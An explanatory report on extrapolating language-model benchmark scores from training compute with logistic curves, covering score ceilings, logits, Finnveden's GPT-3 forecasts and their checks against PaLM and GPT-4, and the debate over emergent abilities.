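# Fitting sigmoids to benchmark scores: compute trends, score ceilings and benchmark weights

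## What is plotted when benchmark scores are set against compute?

A large language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text. Its developers train it on a large body of writing by comparing its predictions with the words that actually follow and adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, to make those words more probable. They then test it on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Bigger training runs have generally brought higher benchmark scores, so forecasters plot scores against the amount of computation used in training, draw a curve through the points, and extend it to future training runs. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) credits two earlier authors, Finnveden and Owen, with extrapolations of this kind, some along straight lines and some along S-shaped curves. More recently,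 *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) fits S-shaped curves to six benchmarks.

Each point on the plot is one model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models, made such a plot for models released in 2023 and 2024, using their scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions with four options each. Most models trained with less than about 10²⁴ operations did no better than guessing. Above that level, scores rose by around 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in computation. The points scatter widely around this trend. DeepSeek-V2 scored 42% with about 10²⁴ operations, while the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 33% with an estimated twenty times as many.

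### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer's machines perform to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. Hardly anyone counts these directly. The usual estimate comes from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, and needs only the number of parameters N and the number of tokens D in the training text (a token is a word or a fragment of one). To process one token, the model multiplies and adds once per parameter, which makes 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters costs about twice that again. The total is 6N per token, and so

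C ≈ 6ND.

Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. For models that use only some of their parameters to process each token, Epoch AI counts only the active parameters.

The developers of many commercial models publish neither N nor D. Epoch AI estimates GPT-4's training compute at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a 90% interval from 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵, a more than fivefold range. It gives no estimate for Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4o, so their scores can't be plotted against compute.

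The compute axis is logarithmic, so equal distances represent equal ratios. This makes small runs easier to tell apart. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple, 2025) covers training budgets from about 9 × 10¹⁷ to 3.8 × 10²² FLOP. On an ordinary axis one metre long, a run of 10²⁰ FLOP would sit less than three millimetres from the left edge, with dozens of smaller runs squeezed into that gap. Progress also appears to follow ratios, in that going from 10²² to 10²³ FLOP helps a model about as much, on the usual measures, as going from 10²³ to 10²⁴, although the second step takes ten times as much compute. The curves in this report therefore use x = log₁₀ C, where a step of 1 is a factor of ten in compute. For Llama 3.1-405B, x is 25.6.

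### Loss, and why it does not give the score

The best-established pattern about compute concerns loss, the model's average error in predicting each token of a test text from the tokens before it. If the model assigns probability p to the token that actually comes next, its error on that token is −ln p. The error is 0.69 when p is 0.5, 2.30 when p is 0.1, and 0 when p is 1.

Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls as a power law in compute, proportional to C^(−0.050), when a developer divides the compute well between model size and data. Ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.050), or about 0.89, so a loss of 2.50 becomes 2.23, and a second tenfold increase brings it to 1.99. Plotting log loss against log compute gives a straight line that slopes downward. The line can't continue forever, because some of what comes next in a text is unpredictable even to a perfect predictor.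 *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore writes the law with a floor, a loss that no amount of compute removes, and treats it as a local description whose slope differs between experiments.

A benchmark score is usually the percentage of questions that the model answers correctly. Finnveden's blog post *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, which extrapolated the scores of OpenAI's GPT-3, begins by warning that scaling laws for loss don't directly predict benchmark scores, because answering benchmark questions is a different task from the one in training.

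In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced how the gap between the two quantities arises in multiple-choice tests. Scoring starts from the probability that the model gives to the correct answer among all possible continuations. The evaluator then discards everything except the listed options, rescales their probabilities to sum to one, and marks the question right if the correct option has the largest share. The result therefore also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. Suppose a small model gives the correct option 2% and its nearest rival 1%, and a larger model gives them 3% and 4%. The larger model gets the question wrong even though it gives the correct option a higher probability than the small model does.

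Schaeffer and colleagues measured how closely each quantity tracked compute on individual questions, using five families of models. On ARC Challenge, a test of school science, the logarithm of the correct answer's probability had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of the questions. After the probability was rescaled over the listed options, only 40% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75, and scoring answers as right or wrong lowered the share further. The total score may still be predictable, since an average over many questions is smoother than the result on any one of them, but these results explain why a smooth loss curve doesn't guarantee it.

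*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell in 18 of them, or 39%. On the rest, scores fell, went up and down, jumped about, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose sharply. The paper counted a task as predictable if a simple transformation of the loss made the trend a straight line. It classed the flat-then-steep cases as irregular, even though it compares their shape to a sigmoid, so the 39% doesn't measure how often an S-shaped curve would fit. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), however, cites evidence that loss does correspond to capability as long as the training data stay the same, even when model size, architecture and settings change.

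Forecasters predict benchmark scores from compute in two ways. A two-stage fit predicts loss from compute and then the score from loss, as *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) does for an average over many tests. A direct fit predicts the score from compute without using loss. If loss follows a pure power law, log loss is a straight-line function of log compute, so plotting the score against either one gives the same curve, except that the axis is reversed and rescaled. The two methods differ once the loss nears its floor, or when errors from the first stage carry into the second.

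### Chance level, ceiling and normalised score

Raw percentages from different tests aren't directly comparable because the tests differ in chance level, the score that random guessing earns. It is about 25% on four-option questions, 50% on two-option questions and 0% on questions where the model has to write out the answer. The number of options usually gives a good enough estimate, but Krajewski and colleagues instead measured chance level by training ten small models and averaging their scores on each multiple-choice test. They got 25.2% on HellaSwag, a four-option test of choosing the sensible ending to a passage, 50.0% on the two-option Winogrande, 29.2% on the easy part of ARC and 21.5% on the hard part. Some models score below chance. Mistral 7B, for example, scored 14% on GPQA Diamond, and Epoch AI attributes such results to models misreading the format of the question.

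The ceiling is the highest score that a benchmark is assumed to allow. Krajewski and colleagues set it at 100%, the obvious value, in their main results. They add that several popular benchmarks contain ambiguous or wrongly labelled questions, on which a perfect model would lose marks, so they also offer a version of their formula with a lower ceiling.

The normalised score places a result between these two limits:

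s = (score − chance level) / (ceiling − chance level).

The normalised score, s, is 0 at chance level and 1 at the ceiling. If a model gets 70% on a four-option test, where guessing gets 25%, and the ceiling is 95%, then s = (70 − 25)/(95 − 25) = 45/70 = 0.64. The model's score is 64% of the way from chance to the ceiling. With a ceiling of 100%, the same result would give 45/75 = 0.60. Multiplying s by the range (70 points with the 95% ceiling) and adding the chance level converts it back to a percentage.

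### The logistic curve

A normalised score can't rise along a straight line forever, because it has to stop at 1. Forecasters therefore often fit a sigmoid, any S-shaped curve that levels off at both ends. The most common is the logistic curve,

s = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(x − m))),

where x is again the base-10 logarithm of compute.

The midpoint m is the value of x at which s is one half. In the example above, with a chance level of 25% and a ceiling of 95%, s is one half at a raw score of 60%. Changing m only shifts the curve left or right, so m measures how much compute the test requires.

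The slope k determines how quickly the score rises with compute. The curve is steepest at the midpoint, where it rises at a rate of k/4 per order of magnitude of compute. Going from s = 0.1 to s = 0.9 takes 4.4/k orders of magnitude, which is about 25,000 times more compute when k = 1 and about 160 times more when k = 2.

The upper limit is the level that the curve approaches but never reaches. For a normalised score it is 1, which corresponds to the ceiling. Some researchers instead fit raw scores and include the limits in the formula. In their two-stage fits, Krajewski and colleagues tested a version with a floor b and a height a, both estimated from the data, which gives an upper limit of a + b. An upper limit estimated this way is a fitted asymptote, as opposed to a ceiling that the forecaster assumes beforehand.

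The following table shows an invented test with k = 1, m = 25, a chance level of 25% and a ceiling of 95%.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Normalised score | Raw score | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | 0.12 | 33.3% | −2 |
| 10²⁴ | 0.27 | 43.8% | −1 |
| 10²⁵ | 0.50 | 60.0% | 0 |
| 10²⁶ | 0.73 | 76.2% | 1 |
| 10²⁷ | 0.88 | 86.7% | 2 |
| 10²⁸ | 0.95 | 91.7% | 3 |

Each tenfold increase in compute around the midpoint adds 16 points. The last tenfold increase in the table adds 5 and takes a thousand times as many additional operations as the step from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵. The curve is symmetric, so it flattens towards the ceiling at the same rate as it steepens away from chance.

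### The logit

The last column of the table rises by exactly 1 in every row. It holds the logit of the normalised score, ln(s/(1 − s)). Rearranging the logistic formula gives s/(1 − s) = exp(k(x − m)), and taking the logarithm leaves

logit(s) = k(x − m),

a straight line in x with slope k, which crosses zero at the midpoint. In raw scores the logit is the logarithm of a simple ratio, the distance already covered above chance divided by the distance left to the ceiling. For the model with 70%, that is ln(45/25) = 0.59.

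Extending the line now gives a forecast. Suppose only the models at 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP exist, and we want to predict how much compute a model will need to reach 90%. The logit of that target is ln(65/5) = 2.56. The line rises by 1 per order of magnitude of compute and is at 0 at 10²⁵ FLOP, so it reaches 2.56 at about 10^27.6 FLOP, or about 370 times the compute of the larger model. Predicting the date also requires an assumption about how fast training runs will grow.

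A score at or below chance has no logit, and neither does a score at or above the assumed ceiling. Near these limits, a small error in the score becomes a large error in the logit. In this example, the logit rises by 0.06 between 60% and 61%, but by 0.71 between 93% and 94%. Noise in the extreme scores will therefore tilt a straight line fitted to the logits with equal weight on every point. Fitting the S-curve to the raw scores avoids this, so the two methods can give different slopes for the same data. Krajewski and colleagues, who fit a different formula, had similar trouble with scores near chance and excluded runs less than five points above it.

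### What the forecaster has to choose

Any forecast of this kind depends on choices including the shape of the curve and the score ceiling. A straight line through the same two raw scores, 43.8% and 60%, would reach 90% at about 10^26.9 FLOP, a fifth of the compute the logistic curve requires. The ceiling affects every logit. Lowering it from 100% to 95% raises the logit of a 70% raw score from 0.41 to 0.59, and also changes the logit of the 90% target.

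The remaining choice is how to weight the benchmarks, since most forecasters want a single line for several tests. Suppose a model has a normalised score of 0.8 in reading and 0.2 in arithmetic. With equal weights, its average is 0.50. If the arithmetic questions are split into four tests, each with a score of 0.2, and all five tests have equal weight, the average drops to 0.32, though the model's answers are the same.

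## How were sigmoids used to extrapolate from GPT-3, and how did the forecasts fare?

Lukas Finnveden fitted sigmoids to GPT-3's benchmark scores in 2020 and added newer models to his graphs in April 2022 and May 2023. He later collected the three posts under the title of the first, *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*. The updates let us compare his curves with the scores of models that didn't exist when he began.

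### The scores and their ceilings

The data come from OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which gives results for eight models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each trained on 300 billion tokens. Finnveden used the few-shot scores, for which the prompt contains several solved examples before the question.

Scores depend heavily on the number of examples in the prompt. On WebQuestions, a test of general knowledge, the largest model scored 14.4% with no examples, 25.3% with one and 41.5% with several. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage, the few-shot format lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20 points and raised the largest model's by 10. A curve fitted to the few-shot LAMBADA scores is therefore steeper than one fitted to the same models' scores without examples.

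Finnveden sorted the tests into 11 categories, such as translation, reading comprehension and arithmetic. He normalised the scores and averaged them, weighting each category equally.

Normalising requires a ceiling for every test. Where OpenAI's paper gave a human score, Finnveden assumed that the maximum was about 5% above it. This can only be a rough rule, because people score 95.6% on HellaSwag and adding five points would put the ceiling above 100%. With a ceiling of exactly 100%, GPT-3's 79.3% on that test is a normalised score of 0.72. Translation is usually measured with BLEU, which scores the overlap between a machine's translation and a human one. Finnveden found no good data on the best achievable BLEU score and "somewhat arbitrarily" guessed 55%. He based neither ceiling on an examination of the test questions.

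### Lines and logistics against log loss

Finnveden rejected the simplest plot, of scores against model size, because all eight models were trained on the same amount of text. That was far more text than the small models needed to use compute efficiently, and only just enough for the largest. The small models therefore scored unusually well for their size, and a trend fitted to size would have been too flat.

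Finnveden plotted scores against the logarithm of loss instead. This assumes that two models with the same loss will get about the same benchmark scores, even if one is a small model trained on a lot of text and the other is a large model trained on little. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* calls this the crucial assumption. Finnveden was comfortable with it because he expected small deviations on individual benchmarks to average out.

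Finnveden then fitted straight lines and logistic curves. Most categories looked fairly linear and improved at similar rates. The exceptions were arithmetic and word-unscrambling, where the smaller models got almost nothing right and scores then rose sharply for larger ones, and ANLI, a set of questions people wrote to fool language models, where even the largest model scored barely above chance. He drew no straight lines for these three categories and no logistic curve for ANLI, but he still included all three in the average.

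He preferred the sigmoid as a median guess because he expected progress to slow near the ceiling, which would make straight-line forecasts too early for scores above 90%. He also thought the sigmoids were more likely to be too pessimistic than too optimistic, since a logistic curve bends soon and the data showed no bend yet. He wrote that progress might stay linear up to 80% or 90%. He called this speculation, and noted that with noisy data it is rarely possible to tell where an S-curve will turn until many points lie beyond the turn.

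### Turning loss into compute

A curve of benchmark score against loss can forecast scores from compute only with a formula that links loss to compute. Kaplan and colleagues had published two such formulas. The first gives the lowest loss achievable with a given amount of compute. The second gives the loss for a model of N parameters trained on D tokens until it stops improving. The two conflict beyond roughly a trillion parameters, where the compute given by the first formula is too little to process the second formula's data even once.

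Finnveden used the second formula and assumed a single pass through the data. After choosing the cheapest combination of N and D for each loss L, he got

N ≈ 1.35 × 10¹⁴ / L^13.2 and D ≈ 4.24 × 10¹³ / L^9.71.

Putting these into C = 6ND gives

C ≈ 3.4 × 10²⁸ / L^22.9.

A loss of 2.0 then corresponds to 4.4 × 10²¹ FLOP and a loss of 1.8 corresponds to 4.9 × 10²² FLOP, so a 10% reduction in loss takes eleven times the compute. Because the exponent is so large, small errors in the formula cause large errors in compute. The converted axis placed GPT-3 at about a sixth of the compute OpenAI had used. Finnveden attributed this to GPT-3 being small enough to need several passes over its data. A slightly different set of constants from the same paper would have made his final estimates two to five times larger.

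### The 2020 forecast

Finnveden estimated that close-to-optimal scores would require at least three orders of magnitude more compute, costing about $1 billion in 2020 prices. He would have been somewhat surprised if a hundredfold increase had been enough, but thought a further hundredfold increase might be. He considered close-to-optimal scores more likely than not after an increase of five to six orders of magnitude, which would have cost between $100 billion and $1 trillion. He was inclined to lower these compute estimates by about one order of magnitude to allow for better algorithms, partly offset by possible shortages of training data.

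OpenAI used about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP to train GPT-3 (6 × 175 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens). Three orders of magnitude more is about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and five to six more is about 3 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹. Finnveden attached no percentage to "close-to-optimal", so nobody can score this forecast exactly. He also warned that the important predictions lay far beyond the data, because he didn't expect models to beat many of these benchmarks within the next hundredfold increase in compute.

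### PaLM in 2022

The first test of the forecasts used PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, trained on 780 billion tokens. Training it took 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, eight times GPT-3's compute. Finnveden added PaLM's results to the sigmoids fitted to GPT-3's scores without refitting them, so this was a held-out test.

PaLM's average fell right on the curve, but its results varied by category. Common-sense reasoning and reading comprehension were on trend, while SuperGLUE, a suite of eight language-understanding tests, was above it. PaLM fell below the curve on completing passages, answering factual questions, and working out which noun a pronoun refers to. It made large gains on ANLI, which had no curve of its own in 2020. Errors in both directions offset each other in the average, and Finnveden gave it little weight because a different weighting of the categories could have moved it.

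PaLM's horizontal position was also partly a guess. Google hadn't published PaLM's loss on the text that OpenAI used, so Finnveden estimated it from PaLM's size and data with the formula from Kaplan and colleagues. GPT-3 had done slightly worse than that formula predicted. If PaLM did too, its points belong a little further left, where the curve is lower, and its results look better by comparison. But PaLM came after two more years of research, and its developers claimed improvements of their own, so Finnveden thought that results that appeared to be on trend might really be below it.

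The test covered too short a step to show much about the shape of the curve. For example, suppose GPT-3 has a normalised score of 0.50 on an invented benchmark, and the logistic slope is k = 1. The table extends both the logistic curve and its tangent at that point.

| Compute relative to GPT-3 | Logistic curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 8 times (PaLM) | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| 64 times (GPT-4) | 0.86 | 0.95 |
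| 1,000 times | 0.95 | 1.25 |

At PaLM's compute, the sigmoid and the line differ by less than two points, much less than the disagreement between categories. An on-trend result there supports the forecast that scores would keep rising at about the same rate, but gives almost no reason to prefer a sigmoid to a line. In 2022, Finnveden conceded that the use of sigmoids was "never that well-motivated" and listed it among his hunches.

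### A new compute axis without new scores

Shortly before the PaLM update, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) had undercut the conversion from loss to compute. It introduced Chinchilla, a model that outperformed others with a similar compute budget because it had fewer parameters and more training text. According to *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024), the law from Kaplan and colleagues has the best model size growing as C^0.73 and the best amount of data as C^0.27, where C is compute, while Chinchilla's has both growing as C^0.50.

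Finnveden redrew his graphs with the new law in 2023. Chinchilla's formula predicts the reducible loss, meaning the part above the floor:

R = 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28.

For PaLM, with N = 540 billion and D = 780 billion, the formula gives R = 0.234. The data term contributes 0.192 of that, because PaLM was trained on too little text for its size. The most compute-efficient model with the same reducible loss would have about 35 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, and would take 7.0 × 10²³ FLOP to train. Google used 3.6 times as much. PaLM therefore moves left by a factor of 3.6 on the new axis, while its scores stay the same.

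The shift grows with scale. The next table shows the least compute that gives the same reducible loss, according to Chinchilla's formulas, as the model sizes and data amounts from Finnveden's 2020 formulas.

| Compute on the 2020 axis (FLOP) | Compute under Chinchilla's law (FLOP) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 3.0 × 10²³ | 3.3 times |
| 10²⁶ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 6.6 times |
| 10²⁸ | 7.0 × 10²⁶ | 14 times |

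Each factor of 100 on the old axis becomes a factor of about 50 on the new one. This compresses the logarithmic scale almost uniformly, so a logistic curve stays nearly logistic but gets steeper. The milestones, however, move a long way. By the same calculation, the 2020 range of 3 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP falls to between 2 × 10²⁷ and 10²⁸, a drop of more than an order of magnitude that involves no new test results.

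For each GPT-3 model, Finnveden took the measured loss, used the older law to find the smallest N and D that would produce it, and entered those into Chinchilla's formula. He didn't enter the model's actual parameter count and 300 billion training tokens because he suspected that OpenAI's training settings had kept the small models from benefiting from so much text. The two methods agree for a model at about 10^21.5 FLOP, but differ by a factor of about 4 for the smallest model and 1.6 for the largest.

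His suspicion about training settings has some support. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) traces part of the gap between the two laws to settings in the earlier experiments, including a warm-up phase at the start of training that was too long for small models. Tuning the settings separately for each model size gave results that agreed closely with Chinchilla's. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* instead stresses that Kaplan and colleagues used smaller models and left some parameters out of their count.

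Chinchilla's advice on how to divide compute has held up better than its loss formula. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirms the advice after altering the original analysis in several ways. But the axis depends on the loss formula. According to *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, the published parameters fit the underlying data poorly, mainly because of rounding. Finnveden's version, with exponents of 0.34 and 0.28, implies that reducible loss falls as C^(−0.154) when N and D are well chosen, while *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* gives an exponent of 0.178. Halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times the compute with the first exponent and about 50 times with the second. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) finds that the formula's predictions get worse as the gap between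 the fitted models and the predicted ones widens, and a forecast several orders of magnitude ahead has to span a wide gap.

### PaLM-2 and GPT-4 in 2023

The 2023 post also compared two new models with curves fitted to both GPT-3 and PaLM. For Google's PaLM-2, the same categories were above, on and below trend as for PaLM. Google hadn't disclosed the model's size, so Finnveden relied on a press leak of 340 billion parameters and 3.6 trillion tokens. He considered 3.9 × 10²⁴ to 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP a safe range for the compute that an efficiently trained equivalent would need. PaLM-2's average was slightly above the curve at the lower end of that range and slightly below it at the upper end. This comparison was separate from the few-shot graphs because Google had reported scores with one example in the prompt.

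OpenAI's report on GPT-4 gave results for only four of the more than 20 benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-4 against the curve |
|---|---|---|
| ARC (hard part) | School science | Above |
| HellaSwag | Choosing a sensible ending | On trend |
| WinoGrande | What a pronoun refers to | Below |
| DROP | Reading comprehension with arithmetic | Below |

The average was again on trend. Finnveden leaned towards calling it slightly below trend, because he had expected a little more from GPT-4 given better algorithms and OpenAI's extra training after the main run. He called the exercise a very noisy extrapolation of four nearly saturated tests.

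Uncertainty about GPT-4's compute adds to the noise. Finnveden used Epoch AI's estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which has an interval spanning more than a factor of five. On a logistic curve with k = 1 that passes through 0.85 at the central estimate, the expected score is 0.79 at one end of the interval and 0.89 at the other. The straight line and the logistic curve in the earlier invented example differ by about the same amount at GPT-4's distance. Four tests with compute this uncertain are therefore not enough to show which of the two shapes is better, or whether a curve made of several joined power laws would extrapolate better than a sigmoid, as one reader objected.

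### The 2023 forecast and later models

A reader of the 2023 post inferred from the GPT-4 graph that 95% was less than two orders of magnitude of compute away. Finnveden replied that he preferred the graph of GPT-3 and PaLM, which covered all the benchmarks. On that graph, 90% was about one order of magnitude away and 95% about three. He didn't give a starting point, but counting from GPT-4, the targets would be about 2 × 10²⁶ and 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

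The last five points take a hundred times more compute because the logistic curve flattens near its ceiling. Both targets are normalised scores, so they also depend on the ceilings Finnveden guessed. If a test's true ceiling is less than 95% of the way from chance to his guess, no model will reach 95% on that test, whatever its compute.

The series ends with GPT-4, which used 64 times GPT-3's compute, an increase of 1.8 orders of magnitude. The 2020 forecast concerned increases of three orders of magnitude or more. Finnveden's checks therefore cover only progress towards the forecast level and don't test when models reach it.

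Scores from later models could extend the record only if their developers disclose enough to estimate training compute. The developers of Llama 3.1-405B did, but they used less than twice GPT-4's estimated compute. On the curve that passes through 0.85 at GPT-4, Llama 3.1-405B should score about three points higher, and a change in the number of prompt examples could easily hide that difference. A high score from a model without a compute estimate, such as GPT-4o, would show that a benchmark was close to its ceiling by a certain date, but not how much compute that required.

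A model that reached 95% with much less than 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP wouldn't by itself discredit the sigmoid, because better algorithms, better data or test questions leaked into the training text could all lift a score above the curve. Finnveden's 2020 estimate already allowed for some algorithmic progress. A score well below the curve would be more informative. If a well-trained model with ten times GPT-4's compute stayed far below 90% on the full set of benchmarks, in the same few-shot format, the fitted slope or the assumed ceilings would have to be wrong.

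## Why would scores follow an S-curve, and which one?

Finnveden called his use of sigmoids a hunch, and his comparisons with PaLM and GPT-4 didn't distinguish a sigmoid from a straight line. Other arguments for an S-shape rely instead on the limits of the score, the mix of easy and hard questions in a test, and the way evaluators mark answers. But these arguments don't all support the same S-curve, and the choice of curve can change a forecast by more than a factor of ten in compute.

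### Scores have limits

A normalised score has to stay between 0 and 1, which rules out a straight line that continues forever but allows many other shapes, including a straight line that stops at 1. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places models and benchmarks on one scale of capability and difficulty, starts from nearly the same shape. Accuracy rises in proportion to capability, except that a model gets 0% on a test that is far too hard and 100% on one that is far too easy. The paper uses a logistic curve, expecting the changes between these stages to be gradual.

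The limits don't make the curve symmetric either. The bend near chance level depends on how models start to answer the first questions correctly, and the bend near the ceiling depends on how they come to answer the last ones, so the two bends can look quite different. The curve can also have a nearly flat stretch in the middle. Suppose scores on half of a test's questions follow a logistic curve with its midpoint at 10²² FLOP, scores on the other half follow one with its midpoint at 10²⁷, and both curves have a slope of k = 2. Between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP, the average score rises by less than two points, from 49.2% to 50.8%, and then it climbs steeply again.

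The lower limit does count against one simple formula, a power law for the remaining error, 1 − s = b/C^c. With little enough compute, this error exceeds 1, so the predicted score is negative. Krajewski and colleagues rejected the formula for a related reason. Under it, gains always shrink as compute grows, but their scores on HellaSwag and the easy part of ARC first accelerated and then slowed.

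### Easy and hard questions

A better reason to expect an S-shape is that questions differ in difficulty. Suppose a test has 100 questions, and a model answers each one correctly once its training compute passes that question's threshold. Two of the thresholds lie below 10²² FLOP, 14 between 10²² and 10²³, 34 between 10²³ and 10²⁴, 34 between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵, 14 between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, and two above 10²⁶. The score is then 2% at 10²² FLOP, 16% at 10²³, 50% at 10²⁴, 84% at 10²⁵ and 98% at 10²⁶. It rises slowly at both ends because few questions are very easy or very hard.

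The score at any level of compute is the share of thresholds below that level, so the mix of questions determines the curve's shape. If the thresholds lie close together, the curve is steep. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* likewise interprets its slope parameter as a measure of how widely the difficulty of a benchmark's tasks varies. Evenly spaced thresholds produce a straight line. A long tail of very hard questions produces a curve that rises quickly and then slowly approaches the ceiling. The curve is symmetric only if the tails of easy and hard questions mirror each other, and test designers have no particular reason to arrange that.

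Real benchmarks differ in their mix of easy and hard questions. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026), which estimates the difficulty of each question from many models' answers, finds questions of almost equal difficulty on one benchmark and a much wider spread on another. Krajewski and colleagues warn that the trend in a benchmark's score depends heavily on its composition, and they leave open how to derive their formula from a mixture of easy and hard questions.

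Averaging over many tasks can produce a smooth curve even when progress on each task is uneven. *EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance, measured how AI agents improved as they worked on 134 long tasks, such as engineering software and proving theorems. Progress on single tasks included long plateaus, sudden breakthroughs and reversals. The average over all the tasks closely followed a logistic curve in the logarithm of working time, and the fit improved steadily as more tasks were included. The study varied how long already trained models worked, so the result illustrates the effect of averaging but doesn't show how scores respond to training compute.

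*EdgeBench* also offers a reason for the symmetric shape. It treats a task as a network of small achievements, where reaching one makes its neighbours easier to reach. In the simplest case, every achievement helps every other equally, and the share reached, s, grows at a rate proportional to s(1 − s), which gives a logistic curve. Something similar might happen in training if skills build on one another, but *EdgeBench* didn't test that.

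### Exact-match scoring

Scoring rules can also produce an S-shape. Many tests give credit only if the whole answer is correct, so a model that gets nine of the ten digits in a sum correct scores the same as one that gets none.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, worked out what this does to a smooth trend. Assume that a model's loss on each token of the correct answer falls as a power law. Their example used model size, but the argument is the same for compute. If the loss per token is ℓ, the model produces the right token with probability exp(−ℓ). An answer of n tokens is entirely correct with probability

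exp(−ℓ)ⁿ = exp(−nℓ),

provided that errors on different tokens are independent. The paper concedes that they aren't, but finds the approximation good enough to reproduce the general pattern.

The following table applies the formula to an invented test with ten-token answers, where the loss per token halves with every tenfold increase in compute.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss per token | Each token correct | Wrong tokens out of ten | Whole answer correct |
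|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 0.8 | 45% | 5.5 | 0.03% |
| 10²³ | 0.4 | 67% | 3.3 | 1.8% |
| 10²⁴ | 0.2 | 82% | 1.8 | 13.5% |
| 10²⁵ | 0.1 | 90% | 1.0 | 36.8% |
| 10²⁶ | 0.05 | 95% | 0.5 | 60.7% |
| 10²⁷ | 0.025 | 98% | 0.2 | 77.9% |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily from the first row, so the model does not change suddenly between 10²³ and 10²⁵ FLOP. But the exact-match score stays near zero for the first two rows and then rises by 12 to 24 points with each tenfold increase in compute.

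Longer answers shift the rise to higher compute without changing its shape. With this loss trend, a model trained with 10²² FLOP would score 45% on a test with one-token answers, but reaching 45% on the ten-token test would take about 3.3 orders of magnitude more compute. This could explain why the smaller GPT-3 models got almost nothing right in Finnveden's arithmetic category before scores rose sharply.

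### Apparent emergence

Researchers call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and it appears suddenly in larger ones. If such jumps were real and unpredictable, no curve fitted to small models could forecast them. Schaeffer and colleagues argued that most reported jumps came from the choice of metric.

They tested this on four models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family, which multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers. When an answer had four or five digits, accuracy jumped at the largest model. When they rescored the same answers by token edit distance, which counts roughly how many symbols are wrong, the jump became a steady improvement. They also generated more test questions. With enough of them, even the smallest models had an accuracy above zero, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically with the length of the answer, as the formula predicts. A short test would miss this,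 because a model with 1.8% accuracy gets about two questions right out of a hundred, and one with 0.03% probably gets none.

The paper also re-examined claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests. More than 92% of these claims involved one of two metrics, exact string match and multiple-choice grade, which both mark an answer as either right or wrong. For Google's LaMDA models, the jumps disappeared when the researchers replaced the multiple-choice grade with the Brier score, the squared error of the probabilities a model gives to the options.

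This evidence doesn't account for every jump. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), which made many of the original claims, had already rescored three BIG-Bench tasks with metrics that give partial credit, and the jumps remained. Schaeffer and colleagues could answer that one of those metrics, a version of ROUGE, is among the few that tend to show emergence. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that breaks persist on some tasks, including modular arithmetic and French-to-English translation.

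Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) give the most detailed reply in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models of one design on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, so that losses were comparable between models. On eight of the 12 tests, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four (two sets of exam questions and two sets of mathematical word problems), scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then rose. The threshold for the exam questions remained when they measured the probability of the correct answer instead of accuracy.

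The Brier score did improve before the threshold, but Du and colleagues showed that this can happen without a model being able to answer more questions. On a four-option question, giving every option a probability of 25% results in a Brier score of 0.75, where lower is better. A model with a worse score can move towards 0.75 just by spreading its probabilities more evenly. Until the loss fell to 2.2, the models did no better than 0.75. The smooth Brier curves for LaMDA are therefore weaker evidence against emergence than they seem.

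The value of 2.2 applies only to that training text because, as Du and colleagues note, losses on different texts aren't comparable. But if such thresholds are common, they matter for forecasts, because scores from models that haven't reached the threshold give no information about how steeply scores will rise afterwards. A smooth curve fitted to those scores would mostly reflect noise.

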